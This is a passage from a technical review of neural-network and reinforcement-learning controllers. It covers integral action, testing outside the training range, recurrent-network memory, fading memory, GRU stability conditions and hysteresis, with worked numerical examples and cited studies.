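Feedback from the measured level would reduce these errors, but without an accumulated error it would not remove them. Zhang and colleagues varied the accumulated error at three combinations of water levels and found that the network's action did not depend on it. The network's gain in a step test on that input alone would therefore be zero.

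Training on many tanks makes such a table useless. Within the ranges the researchers used, holding 9 cm takes 1.2 volts in the most favourable tank and 4.6 volts in the least favourable. A network without memory can't compute the voltage it needs from the setpoint and the two levels alone. The accumulated error keeps changing until the voltage is right, so the network has to learn to use this error.

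Most networks hide their tables in thousands of weights, but *SD-DPC* (2026) learns rules short enough to write down. For a two-tank system, its pump command is

0.62r + 1.47·cos(2x₁) + 2.14·cos(2x₂) − 3.49·cos(2r), clipped to the range from 0 to 1,

where r is the setpoint and x₁ and x₂ are the upper and lower levels. The two terms in r supply a different base command for each setpoint. The gain for the lower level also varies. As long as the command is within its limits, a small rise in that level lowers it by 1.7 times the rise at a level of 0.2 and by 3.6 times the rise at 0.5. The rule contains no accumulated error, so its accuracy depends on its coefficients. When the researchers kept the same terms but fitted the coefficients to the actions of another network, the result was a steady offset and a tracking loss about seventeen times as large.

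### Other ways to add integral action

A designer can put an integrator at the network's output instead of giving the network the accumulated error as an input. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, gave a network two outputs for each action. One goes directly to the plant. The other goes to an integrator, whose running total is added to the first, with a correction against windup. During training, a temporary penalty discourages large values of either output. Training determines what the integrator accumulates, which need not be the error.

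Researchers trained 550 networks of each kind for a simulated power grid and 550 for a simulated electric motor. The table gives the steady-state results for the best network of each kind, measured as the average square root of the scaled error, so lower values are better.

| Controller | Power grid | Motor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.0528 | 0.1236 |
| Network with integrator | 0.0273 | 0.0473 |
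| Proportional-integral | 0.0276 | 0.0002 |

The integrator lowered this measure by 48% on the grid and 62% on the motor. The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 52%, but that appears to be the share that remained on the grid. On the motor, a conventional controller was still far more accurate at steady state. The networks with an integrator also learned more slowly and varied more between training runs, and their median result on the motor was slightly worse than the ordinary networks'.

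In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) gave a neural-network controller for the TCV tokamak in Switzerland an extra input, the average error in the plasma current since the start of the run. In simulations with three random seeds, this considerably reduced the persistent error in the current, while the errors in the plasma's shape rose slightly. They chose an average because it stays within a convenient numerical range. But an average is weaker than a true integrator, which keeps a running total of the error. A constant error has a constant average, so the loop can settle with some error left, which a running total would not allow.

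A network can also output changes in the action rather than the action itself, as in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), a study of a simulated polymerisation reactor. The changes add up, so the action settles only when the network's output is zero. That output can be zero when the error is not, so an offset is still possible.

The most recent evidence comes from another tokamak, EXL-50U in China. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a simulation of one plasma discharge and tested it on a simulation of another. The target height rose by 50 mm, stayed there and returned to zero. They scored each controller by summing its error multiplied by time, which penalises errors that last. The network scored 14.1, a conventional PID controller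 6.7, and the network with an added integral of the error 3.1. Adding the integral raised the network's average voltage from 24 to 30 volts, still less than the PID controller's 36.

### Steps outside the practised range

Integral action corrects a wrong final value only if the loop is stable, and stability can depend on which setpoints the training included. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) simulated a reactor in which a raw material turns into a product, which then turns into waste. They trained two controllers on nine setpoints for the product's concentration, from 0.1 to 0.8 mol/m³. One was an ordinary network, and the other used a network to continuously adjust the gains of a built-in PID controller.

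At a setpoint of 0.075, just below the training range, the ordinary network tracked poorly and the PID version did well. At 0.88, above the range, the PID version became unstable. Heating the reactor normally raises the concentration, but near the maximum concentration more heat mainly destroys the product, so the controller's gain has to fall and may have to change sign. The PID version had not been trained in this region and kept the gain high. After the researchers added the maximum to the training setpoints, it lowered the gain, the loop was stable, and its score improved from −4.04 to −2.07. The concentration setpoint only moved upward in the training and test schedules, so the results provide little evidence about downward steps.

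Tracey and colleagues measured how performance falls as the targets move away from those used in training. They trained a network on one sequence of plasma currents and shapes, then changed the targets without retraining it. With the original targets, the errors were 0.5 kA in current and 0.67 cm in shape, and the reward was 98.5 out of 100.

| Change in the target | Error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
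| Current 10 kA higher | 2.8 kA | 94.7 |
| Current 20 kA higher | 5.7 kA | 89.9 |
| Current 50 kA lower | 6.3 kA | 76.7 |
| Position 2 cm lower | 0.78 cm | 97.3 |
| Position 10 cm lower | 3.4 cm | 84.7 |
| Position 20 cm lower | 4.9 cm | 33.5 |

A test with the 2 cm shift would not have revealed that the network fails to form the required plasma shape at 20 cm. The current error was similar for a rise of 20 kA and a fall of 50 kA, which suggests that the response may depend on direction, but the table has no rise and fall of equal size to compare.

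Two newer studies make better comparisons. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (2026) tests tokamak controllers on ramps from 495 kA to 400, 500 and 600 kA, which are changes of −95, 5 and 105 kA. It counts any run that ends early as a failure and averages the error only over completed runs, because a run that fails quickly can have a deceptively small average error. For a simulated pH plant, *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) maps the starting values from which a controller can reach each target pH without violating its limits. A fixed feedback law could make a smaller range of changes than model predictive control, which could make larger changes when it planned ten samples ahead instead of three. The data for the plant model came from a test signal with many levels, chosen to excite the plant at a range of amplitudes as well as frequencies.

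### Is wide random training enough?

Randomising the setpoints and the plant widely enough in simulation might prevent all these failures, and some of the evidence supports this. When Zhang and colleagues moved their networks to the real double tank and opened a leak in the upper tank that none of the simulations had included, both versions still reached the setpoints. Xing and colleagues tested one fixed network with an integral term on four simulated plasmas, and it scored between 2.0 and 3.1 on all of them.

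The unaided networks in the tank study had the same random setpoints and tanks as the networks aided by an untuned controller, but they still handled the highest level poorly. A network learns about a level when the water actually reaches it, not merely when that level is the setpoint, which is why the untuned controller helped so much.

A controller may also perform worse when conditions are near the limits of the range randomised in training. On the TCV tokamak, a network that Tracey and colleagues had trained to control the plasma's shape very accurately had an error of 0.86 cm, compared with 0.18 cm in simulation. A network trained with a less strict reward did worse in simulation, at 0.35 cm, but better on the machine, at 0.70 cm. The researchers suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the limit of the values used in training, though they did not test this separately.

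Instead of being trained for every possible change, a controller can estimate the change as it runs. In *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026), a learned predictive controller for a simulated population of neurons failed when the population's gain, or how strongly it responds to input, increased without any direct sign of it. Giving the controller a running estimate of that one gain removed the failure.

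Training over a wide range does not restore amplitude scaling, even when it succeeds. The aided tank networks, for example, reached all their levels partly by using a higher gain far from the setpoint. Good results at many setpoints also do not show how step size and direction affect the response. The test sequence in the earlier tank study was 2, 6, 9, 4 and 1 cm. It includes a 3 cm step up from 6 cm and a 3 cm step down from 4 cm, but these start from different levels, so a difference between the responses could come from the tank, the network or both.

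## Controllers that remember: recent observations, recurrent networks and fading memory

A controller with memory can respond differently to two identical steps from the same level, depending on what came before. Most of the rules so far had no memory. Designers mainly add it either by giving an ordinary network a fixed window of recent observations, such as the last three level readings, or by using a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from sample to sample.

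When an engineer step-tests a controller on its own, the wait needed between two tests depends on the controller's kind of memory. A memoryless controller needs no wait, and one with a window of observations requires waiting a known number of samples. For a recurrent network the wait depends on the weights, and in some networks the effect of earlier inputs never fades completely. Designers still often prefer recurrent networks, because a window contains only as much of the past as they chose to supply. *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (Bonassi and Scattolini, 2021) states that networks with a window typically learn long-term behaviour less accurately.

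### A window forgets completely

Suppose the window holds the present error and the k errors before it. Once the error has stayed constant for k samples after a change, every entry in the window is the same, and nothing earlier can affect the action. If a second step arrives sooner, the window contains both changes at once, and a nonlinear network may respond to the combination. Take the rule

u_t = e_t + ReLU(e_t − e_{t−2} − 1),

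which gives an extra push when the error has risen by more than 1 over two samples. The error starts at 0, and the table shows the response to two steps of 1, one sample apart.

| Sample | First step alone | Second step alone | Sum | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At sample 1 the error has risen by 2 within the window, so the action is 3 instead of 2. If the second step arrives at sample 2 or later, adding the two separate responses gives the correct action at every sample. An engineer who always waited that long between steps of 1 would therefore find that the responses add exactly. A single step of 2 would reveal the extra push, since the action would be 3 for two samples before settling at 2.

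In a closed loop, a setpoint step affects the controller for longer than its window of past errors covers, because the level keeps changing until the plant settles. With readings every two seconds, a window of two past errors covers only four seconds, but in a slow tank the errors in it may keep changing for many minutes.

### When the window holds past actions

Many process-control designs also put the controller's own past actions in the window. Spielberg and colleagues give their network the current and past measurements, the past actions and the current distance from the setpoint. The network has no hidden state, but actions that have left the window can still affect its output, because each past action in the window depended on the actions before it.

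One past action is enough for this. Under the rule

u_t = 0.9·u_{t−1} + 0.1·e_t,

an error of 1 that lasts for a single sample raises the action by 0.1. Ten samples later 35% of that effect remains, and it takes 44 samples to fall below 1%. If the weight on the past action is 1 instead of 0.9, the effect never fades. The rule is then an integrator, so a network that receives its last action can compute a running total of the error even if nobody supplies one as an input.

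If the software returns the past action to the network after clipping rather than before, the integrator can't wind up. In the earlier windup example, the actuator would then have left its limit at the first sample after the error changed sign, instead of 10 or 30 seconds later.

Using past actions as inputs also complicates a test of the controller alone. If the engineer holds those inputs constant, an observation stops affecting the output once it leaves the window. The effect may last much longer if the network receives its own outputs, as it does in operation. Only a test that feeds the outputs back shows how the controller will behave on the plant.

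Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, combine both kinds of memory by controlling a simulated bioreactor with a recurrent network that also receives a window of past states and actions. The software draws each action at random from a normal distribution, so two identical tests can produce different actions. Because the actions return as inputs, one random draw can affect the rest of the test.

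### Fading memory and incremental stability

A controller has fading memory if the influence of old inputs on its present action dies away with time. Bernard Coleman introduced the idea for materials such as polymers, whose stress depends on how they were stretched before. Stephen Boyd and Leon Chua reformulated it in 1985 for systems with inputs and outputs. *State-space fading memory* (Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to systems with an internal state, which include recurrent networks.

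To define it, take two copies of the same controller, A and B, with hidden states h, inputs x and actions u. The controller has fading memory if, at every time t,

|u_A(t) − u_B(t)| ≤ β(|h_A(0) − h_B(0)|, t) + γ(max w(t − s)·|x_A(s) − x_B(s)|),

where the maximum is over all times s up to t. The functions β and γ are zero when the two copies don't differ and grow with the difference, and β also falls towards zero as time passes. The memory kernel w gives each past difference a weight between 0 and 1. This weight never rises with age and eventually approaches zero.

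The stirred tank from the first section illustrates such a bound. For a plant of this type with time constant τ, Bainier and colleagues give the kernel e^(−age/2τ) and a γ that doubles its input. Suppose two tanks start at the same concentration, and their inflows differed by up to 1 until an hour ago but have been identical since. With τ = 10 minutes, the inequality limits the current difference between the tanks to 2·e^(−3), or 0.10. The real difference is at most e^(−6), or 0.0025. A kernel gives only an upper limit, so the effect of past inputs may fade much faster than the kernel does.

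Incremental input-to-state stability is a closely related property of the hidden state:

|h_A(t) − h_B(t)| ≤ β(|h_A(0) − h_B(0)|, t) + γ(max |x_A(s) − x_B(s)|).

The effect of an old difference in the inputs fades once the inputs agree, even though this bound has no kernel to discount it. We can take the moment they begin to agree as a new starting time, and the two states at that moment as new starting states. The γ term is then zero and the β term decays to zero, so the states converge. Bainier and colleagues prove that incremental stability implies fading memory if the system's equations don't change with time, the inputs are bounded and the starting states come from a bounded set.

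For step tests, this means that history stops mattering if the engineer first holds the input constant for long enough. *Echoes of the Past* (2025) distinguishes systems in which one rate of convergence covers all starting states and inputs from systems in which the rate depends on them. In the second kind, a wait that was long enough before one test may be too short before another.

A system with fading memory need not obey superposition. If we pass the stirred tank's output through 5·tanh, the result has fading memory but doesn't scale in proportion to step size. Boyd and Chua showed that, under mild assumptions, this structure, a stable linear system followed by a memoryless nonlinear formula, can approximate any time-invariant system with fading memory as closely as one likes.

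### A test on the weights of a GRU

For some recurrent networks, an engineer can prove incremental stability from the weights alone. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a common type that uses gates, numbers between 0 and 1, to control how much of the old state it keeps. With input x and hidden state h, the next state h⁺ and the output u are

h⁺ = z·h + (1 − z)·tanh(W_r·x + U_r·(f·h) + b_r),

z = σ(W_z·x + U_z·h + b_z),

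f = σ(W_f·x + U_f·h + b_f),

u = U_o·h + b_o.

Here σ is the sigmoid, and the gates z and f multiply the state entry by entry. Each entry of the new state is a weighted average of the old entry and a tanh output, so an entry that starts between −1 and 1 stays there.

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that a GRU with inputs and starting states between −1 and 1 is incrementally stable if

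‖U_r‖·(¼‖U_f‖ + σ̄_f) < 1 − ¼·‖U_z‖·(1 + φ̄_r)/(1 − σ̄_z).

The norm ‖U‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of U. The numbers σ̄_f, σ̄_z and φ̄_r are upper limits on the two gates and the tanh, calculated from the weights and biases. The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. Roughly, the condition requires the feedback from the old state to be weak even when the gates let through as much of it as they can.

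The simplest case has one hidden unit and gates fixed at 0.5, which happens when all the gates' weights and biases are zero. The condition then reduces to 0.5·|U_r| < 1, so U_r must be smaller than 2 in magnitude. With U_r = 1 and b_r = 0, the update is

h⁺ = 0.5h + 0.5·tanh(W_r·x + 0.5h).

The slope of tanh is at most 1, so a difference between two states shrinks to at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of its size at each sample, and less than 1% remains after 17 samples. The table compares this bound with two copies that start at h = 0 and h = 1 and receive the same constant input, with W_r = 3.

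| Samples | Bound on the difference | Difference, input 0 | Difference, input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.001 |
| 17 | 0.0075 | 0.0071 | below 0.0001 |

The bound is nearly exact when the input is zero. When the input is 1, the tanh is saturated and hardly responds to the old state, so the difference halves at each sample and falls below 1% after 7 samples. This controller therefore forgets faster at a large constant input than at a small one. An engineer who measured its memory at an input of 1 would not wait long enough before a test at an input near zero.

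The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Bonassi and colleagues say that a version of it for more general starting states may be very conservative. For example, the one-unit GRU with U_r = −2.5 fails the condition, but the difference between two states still shrinks by at least half at each sample, faster than the guarantee for U_r = 1. The negative feedback partly cancels the old state, and the condition doesn't account for this because it uses only absolute values. With U_r above 2, the GRU can actually fail to forget, as the next section explains.

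### A controller trained to meet the condition

Designers can also impose the condition during training. Bonassi and Scattolini did this for a simulated system of four connected water tanks, where two pumps feed the tanks and sensors measure two of the levels. They trained one GRU to predict the levels from the pump flows, and a second GRU, with three layers of five units, to choose flows that make the predicted levels follow a smoothed version of the setpoints. The training loss for each network included a penalty whenever a layer violated the condition.

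In operation, the controller receives the smoothed setpoints plus a correction for the difference between the measured and predicted levels. On a test sequence that used the learned model instead of the tanks, the controller scored 87% on a scale where 100% is perfect tracking. Small steady errors remained, and a change in one level briefly disturbed the other.

Bonassi and Scattolini show that the levels in the whole loop stay bounded if the real plant is stable and both networks are incrementally stable. This doesn't prove that the loop forgets past differences in state. Two copies of the controller with different hidden states take different actions, which change the measurements, so the copies no longer receive the same inputs. As Bainier and colleagues note, incremental stability carries over to connected systems if they meet a small-gain condition, which roughly means that a difference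 shrinks as it travels around the loop.

The training loss also left out the tracking error during the first samples of each sequence, because the network started from a random hidden state whose effect needed time to fade. The researchers call these samples the washout period. A step test soon after the controller is switched on may therefore record behaviour that training never penalised.

### How long an LSTM needs to recover

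A proof that the effect of past inputs on a network eventually fades is of limited use if the fading could take an hour. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a recovery time for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older gated design with two internal states, the hidden state and the cell state. If an LSTM is run separately on two input sequences that differ at first and agree from some moment on, the recovery time is the number of samples from that moment until the two outputs are within a chosen tolerance of each other and stay there.

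The recovery time depends on the inputs, but the researchers derive an upper bound from the weights alone. They calculate the largest values that the gates and states can reach, and use these to limit how much of a difference between two states can remain from one sample to the next. This gives each layer a factor ρ, which must be below 1. Starting from the largest possible difference, they count the samples until the bound falls within the tolerance. The limits on the states also restrict the gates, which tightens the limits on the states, so repeating the first calculation improves the bound.

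The test used 20 one-unit LSTMs with random weights. The input was 0.5 except for one sample at 1.0. Twenty rounds of tightening lowered ρ by 32% on average and guaranteed that all 20 networks forget. Without the tightening, the calculation was too crude to prove this for some of the networks, although they could forget too.

A more practical experiment used an LSTM with 22 units to predict the levels in two tanks from the pump input and the current levels. A controller could use this network for planning, but the network is not itself a controller. Yoshihara and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushed ρ below a target between 0.5 and 0.9. Lower targets shortened the recovery time but made the predictions less accurate. If we ignore the constant factors in the bound, a difference takes 44 samples to fall below 1% of its initial size when ρ is 0.9, and 7 samples when ρ is 0.5.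 The tightening helped much less here than with the one-unit networks.

The researchers expect accuracy to fall more in tasks that need long memory, and warn that the method can be counterproductive if the modelled system is unstable. The calculation uses only the weights and the input range, so it should also apply to an LSTM controller tested alone, but they didn't try one.

### Erasing the hidden state

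The most direct way to test whether a trained controller uses its memory is to erase that memory and change nothing else. Researchers at OpenAI did this in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). They trained an LSTM in simulations with randomly varied physics, then had it flip a cube 50 times in a simulated hand. In 10,000 trials, they reset its hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips.

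Without a memory reset, the average time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds for the first flip to about 4 seconds later on. After each reset, it rose sharply and then fell again. The rise was smaller than the initial delay, probably because the hand already held the cube in a good position. The cube and the hand's physics hadn't changed, so the loss of memory must have caused the slower flips.

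In other trials the researchers kept the hidden state and changed the physics instead. The controller then dropped the cube more often than after a reset, perhaps because its actions still suited the old physics, so outdated memory may do more harm than no memory. The researchers also disabled a random joint after the 10th flip. The controller adapted, but never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start. It might have stored something about the intact hand that it couldn't revise, or had less practice with the broken one.

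To find out what the hidden state contained, the researchers trained a small network to predict the cube's size and mass from it. At the start of a trial, the network did no better than chance at telling whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Later it was right about size more than 80% of the time, but only 50–60% of the time about mass, which matters less for turning the faces.

The real robot hand seemed more likely to drop the cube after getting stuck on a difficult rotation. The researchers suspected that the network's memory of how the cube moved had faded while the cube was nearly motionless for several seconds, but they didn't measure this. The same could happen in process control, where a plant may sit at its setpoint for hours before the next step.

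### Controllers that use memory to adapt

Memory lets a controller respond differently to the same step on different plants. In *RAPTOR* (2025), Eschmann, Albani and Loianno trained one small recurrent network, with 2,084 weights and biases, to fly many kinds of quadrotor. They trained 1,000 controllers, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained the recurrent network to imitate all of them. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg and adapted within milliseconds. A network without memory would have to choose actions that are safe for every vehicle, so it would fly the more agile ones too cautiously.

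Adaptation can take much longer in process control. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) trained a GRU network to adjust the two gains of a proportional-integral controller, using simulated processes with different gains, time constants and delays. In their tests, the setpoint switched between 1 and −1 every 11 units of time, and the network adjusted the controller's gains four times per switch.

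Both controller gains came within 10% of their final values after one setpoint change for fast processes with a high gain, but only after 13 changes for slow processes with a low gain. The loop could therefore respond differently to the same setpoint step early and late in the run, although even in the slowest case the response was reasonable after one change. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Second Order Systems* (McClement, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to controllers with a derivative term. It scores step responses only after the network has had time to adapt, so the scores don't describe the first step after start-up.

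The hidden state starts at zero, which in the trained network corresponds to a high process gain, so the network makes small adjustments at first. The hidden state then moves away from this starting point as data arrive. By the end, two combinations of its 100 numbers accounted for 98% of its variation between processes, and they corresponded closely to the process's gain and time constant. When the researchers doubled a process's gain during a run, the adapting controller had a squared tracking error of 0.0032, compared with 0.0290 with fixed gains.

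This controller has a second memory outside the hidden state. At each step the network changes the two gains, and it receives their current values as inputs. The gains are therefore running totals of its past actions. To reproduce the response to the first step, an engineer would have to reset the gains as well as the hidden state.

Guaranteeing that such a controller forgets quickly could limit what it learns. If the tuner's hidden state forgot as fast as that of the one-unit GRU with U_r = 1, any difference in that state would shrink by 99% within 17 updates, or about four setpoint changes. The slowest processes needed 13 setpoint changes to tune. The tuner could still improve over those 13 changes, because the gains would preserve its earlier adjustments, but it would have to infer the process's behaviour again from recent data.

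## Hysteresis: when the final value depends on the route

Some controllers show hysteresis, which means that their steady output depends on the path by which the input reached its value, even when the input moves very slowly. If an engineer raises the input of such a controller to some value and waits for hours, the output can differ from what it would be if the engineer had lowered the input to the same value and waited just as long. Household thermostats work this way by design. In *Ask the Experts* (IEEE Control Systems Magazine, 2007), control engineer Dennis Bernstein gives the example of a thermostat set to 70 °F that turns the furnace on at 68 °F and off at 72 °F. At 70 °F, the furnace is on if the house is warming and off if it is cooling.

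Hysteresis requires multistability, meaning that the same constant input has more than one stable steady state. The system can then follow one state while the input rises and another while it falls. If each input has only one stable steady state, a slowly changing input must produce the same output in both directions. Bernstein points out that the rising and falling inputs must also lead to different states, and that those states must produce different outputs. An incrementally stable controller can't be hysteretic, because two copies of it converge whenever they receive the same input.

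### Lag, slow forgetting and integrators

The word hysteresis comes from the Greek for lagging behind, and Bernstein calls it a misnomer. Almost any system with dynamics traces a loop when its output is plotted against an input that rises and falls. For example, the inflow concentration of the stirred tank with a time constant of 10 minutes might rise from 0 to 1 over 100 minutes, then fall at the same rate. When the inflow passes 0.5, the tank is at 0.4 on the way up and at 0.6 on the way down. If each ramp takes 1,000 minutes instead, the two values are 0.49 and 0.51. This loop is only lag because it closes as the input slows, whereas a hysteresis loop stays open however slow the ramp is.

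A controller can look hysteretic in a short test if the effect of past errors fades slowly. Under the rule u_t = 0.999·u_{t−1} + 0.001·e_t, an error's effect takes about 4,600 samples to fall to 1% of its initial size, which is more than two and a half hours at one sample every two seconds. An engineer who waited ten minutes after each change would find a large gap between the rising and falling outputs. The gap would shrink if the engineer repeated the test at a tenth of the speed.

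An integrator's output depends on its entire past input. If the input swings up and down ten times as slowly, the integrator's input-output loop becomes ten times as tall. But Morris, in *What is Hysteresis?*, does not count integrators as hysteretic, and proposes that a hysteretic system must have several stable equilibria and settle much faster than its input changes. An integrator with a constant nonzero input has no equilibrium, because its output keeps growing.

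In a stable loop, an integrator also stops depending on the past. If the setpoint of the stirred tank is 1, the error is zero only when the action is 1, so a controller that is just an integrator must end with a total of 1, whatever happened earlier. Windup can delay this but doesn't change the final value.

Under Morris's definition, hysteresis also depends partly on how fast the input changes. In magnets, the classic hysteretic material, thermal motion can make the two branches merge if the magnetic field changes slowly enough. It is therefore sensible to test a controller with a ramp that is slow compared with the controller's settling time, and to check that halving the ramp's speed doesn't change the result.

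### One GRU unit with two resting states

The one-unit GRU of the previous section always forgets if its recurrent weight U_r is between 0 and 2. Now let U_r be 4 and keep both gates at 0.5. If y stands for W_r·x + b_r, the combined effect of the input and the bias, the update is

h⁺ = 0.5h + 0.5·tanh(2h + y),

and the unit is at rest when

h = tanh(2h + y).

At y = 0, this equation has three solutions: 0, 0.958 and −0.958. A deviation of 0.01 from 0 grows to 0.015 at the next sample, so the unit moves away from 0. The same deviation from either of the other two shrinks to about 0.006, so both are stable. With no input, the unit therefore rests at 0.958 or −0.958, depending on its past.

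Suppose it rests at −0.958 and y rises slowly. The lower stable state moves up, the unstable state moves down, and when they meet both disappear. At that point the right-hand side of the equation has a slope of exactly 1 in h, which gives 2(1 − h²) = 1, or h = −0.707. Solving for y gives

y = artanh(−0.707) + 2·0.707 = −0.881 + 1.414 = 0.533.

Once y rises above 0.533, only the upper state is left, and the unit jumps to it. When y falls again, the unit stays in the upper state until y reaches −0.533.

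| y | Output while y rises slowly | Output while y falls slowly |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.989 | −0.989 |
| −0.5 | −0.986 | 0.802 |
| 0 | −0.958 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | 0.986 |
| 0.6 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The loop gets narrower as U_r decreases. The unit switches at ±0.208 for U_r = 3 and at ±0.020 for U_r = 2.2, and the loop vanishes at U_r = 2. A narrow loop can still separate very different outputs. For U_r = 2.2, the two resting values at y = 0 are 0.50 and −0.50.

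### What small steps miss

Suppose an engineer finds this unit at −0.958 and applies steps from y = 0, removing each one after the output settles. The engineer would record the following:

| Step in y | Output during the step | Change | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.946 | 0.012 | −0.958 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | 0.156 | −0.958 |
| 0.6 | 0.989 | 1.946 | 0.958 |
| 0.6 again | 0.989 | 0.031 | 0.958 |

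Any number of upward steps of 0.53 or less would leave the unit where it started, as would a downward step of any size. Those records contain no evidence of a second state. A single step of 0.6 moves the unit to the upper state, and from then on it responds to every step differently than it did before. A second step of 0.6 has about one sixtieth of the effect of the first.

Only an input below −0.533 moves the unit back. If its inputs never go that low, the unit stays switched until someone resets the hidden state. Morris describes a biological switch with this property, made of two genes that repress each other. Adding a chemical turns it on, but turning it off that way would require a negative concentration, so the experimenters used heat instead.

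A slow ramp can also miss the second state. If y moves only between −0.4 and 0.4, the unit follows one branch in both directions and the plot shows no loop. The output still depends on the past, because a different start would have put the unit on the other branch.

Whether a large step switches the unit also depends on how long the step lasts. A step of 0.6 has to last 23 samples. If the engineer removes it after 22, the unit falls back to −0.958. A step of 1 needs only 6. During the step of 0.6, the unit spends much of its time near −0.7, where the lower state has only just disappeared. After 10 samples it is at −0.71 and moving by less than 0.02 per sample, so someone who stopped recording there might take this for the final value. *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems* (Jordan, Sokół and Park, 2019) calls such places slow points.

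### Larger networks and cells built to be bistable

Jordan and colleagues analysed the resting states of a continuous-time GRU with zero input. They found that a single unit has one or two stable states, apart from the borderline case at which the second appears. The update gate z changes only how fast the unit approaches them. Two bistable units that don't influence each other have four stable states as a pair. With connections between two units, the researchers found up to 11 resting points, stable and unstable, in an arrangement that could store five distinct memories. For some weights, a pair has no stable resting state and oscillates forever, so it would never reach a final value in a step test.

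The same behaviour occurs in simpler networks. Lynch and Borresen (2016), in *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules*, name nonlinearity and feedback as its two essential ingredients. Their single neuron follows

x⁺ = b + 0.5x + 3σ(x),

where σ is the sigmoid and b a bias, which they raised and then lowered. The equation has two stable states for b between −1.71 and −1.29, and their plot shows a loop in that region.

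In a further test they changed the bias and the weight on σ(x) together. The plot showed a large loop when the state started at 10 and only a small one when it started at −10. The small loop shrank when they made the increments of the ramp smaller, so by Bernstein's criterion at least part of it must have been lag.

Some designers want this kind of memory and build it into each unit. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, modelled their cell on biological neurons that can stay in either of two states. Its update is

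h⁺ = c·h + (1 − c)·tanh(U·x + a·h),

where c is a gate and a is a feedback gain between 0 and 2 that the network adjusts as it runs. The cell has one resting state without input if a is at most 1, and two if a is larger. In the one-unit GRU, the corresponding gain is the recurrent weight times the reset gate, 4 × 0.5 = 2. Vecoven and colleagues argue that a GRU can't be bistable because its reset gate stays below 1. This is true of the gate on its own, but the weight can make up for it, as the example and the analysis by Jordan and colleagues both show.

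One test of the bistable cell required a network to read a sequence of random numbers and then output the first one. Guessing gives a mean squared error of about 1. For sequences of 600 numbers, GRUs and LSTMs did no better than guessing. The bistable cell had an error of 0.16, and a version in which the units adjust each other's gains had an error of 0.0005. For sequences of only 5 numbers, the GRU was more accurate than either bistable version. Bistability thus helped when the network had to hold information for a long time, but was unnecessary for short delays.

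### Does training produce several stable states?

Training, rather than the designer, sets an ordinary GRU's recurrent weights, so it matters whether training tends to make them large enough. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, measured this using what they call variability amongst attractors. They run the network on a batch of typical input sequences and stop each run at a random moment. They then give all the resulting hidden states the same constant input for a long time, usually 2,000 samples. The measure is the number of different end states reached divided by the number of hidden states, so four hidden states that lead to two different end states give 0.5. Because the hidden states come from real sequences, the measure leaves out any stable state that the network would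 never reach in operation.

Most of the networks had a single stable state before training. On tasks with long delays, the error began to fall when the measure began to rise. In one comparison of three training runs with the same kind of LSTM, only the run in which the measure rose and stayed high learned the task well.

In one reinforcement learning task, an agent saw a signal at the start of a corridor 200 cells long, walked to the junction at the far end, and had to turn in the direction the signal had indicated. A GRU estimated the value of each action, and the agent took the action with the highest estimate. The agent's reward and the number of states the network could reach increased together during training.

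A correlation over three runs per setting can't show which change caused the other, but Lambrechts and colleagues also intervened by adjusting the weights before training to create more reachable end states, a procedure they call warmup. On recalling the first number, ordinary networks still had errors above 0.5 after training, while warmed-up networks had errors below 0.001. In the long corridor, warmed-up networks generally found the best policy sooner. Warmup did not help with classifying scrambled images of digits, which depends less on holding one fact for a long time, and it made LSTMs and GRUs worse at that task.

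The measure can count slow forgetting as multistability. Under the rule with a factor of 0.999, 14% of a difference between two states remains after 2,000 samples, and Lambrechts and colleagues treat end states as different if they are more than 0.0001 apart. Some of the states they counted may therefore have still been converging.

For process control, these results suggest that training is most likely to create several stable states when the reward depends on something the controller observed long ago and can no longer measure. For example, a controller might detect only at start-up which of two raw materials is in the tank. A controller that can read everything it needs from the current level and setpoint has less use for a permanent memory, though training could still produce one by accident.

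### Convergence near one state says little about the others

More recent work on trained controllers seems at first to suggest the opposite. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to navigate mazes and play simple video games. Each network repeated the same maze or level many times and kept its hidden state from one attempt to the next. After some attempts, both its behaviour and its hidden state settled into a repeating cycle.

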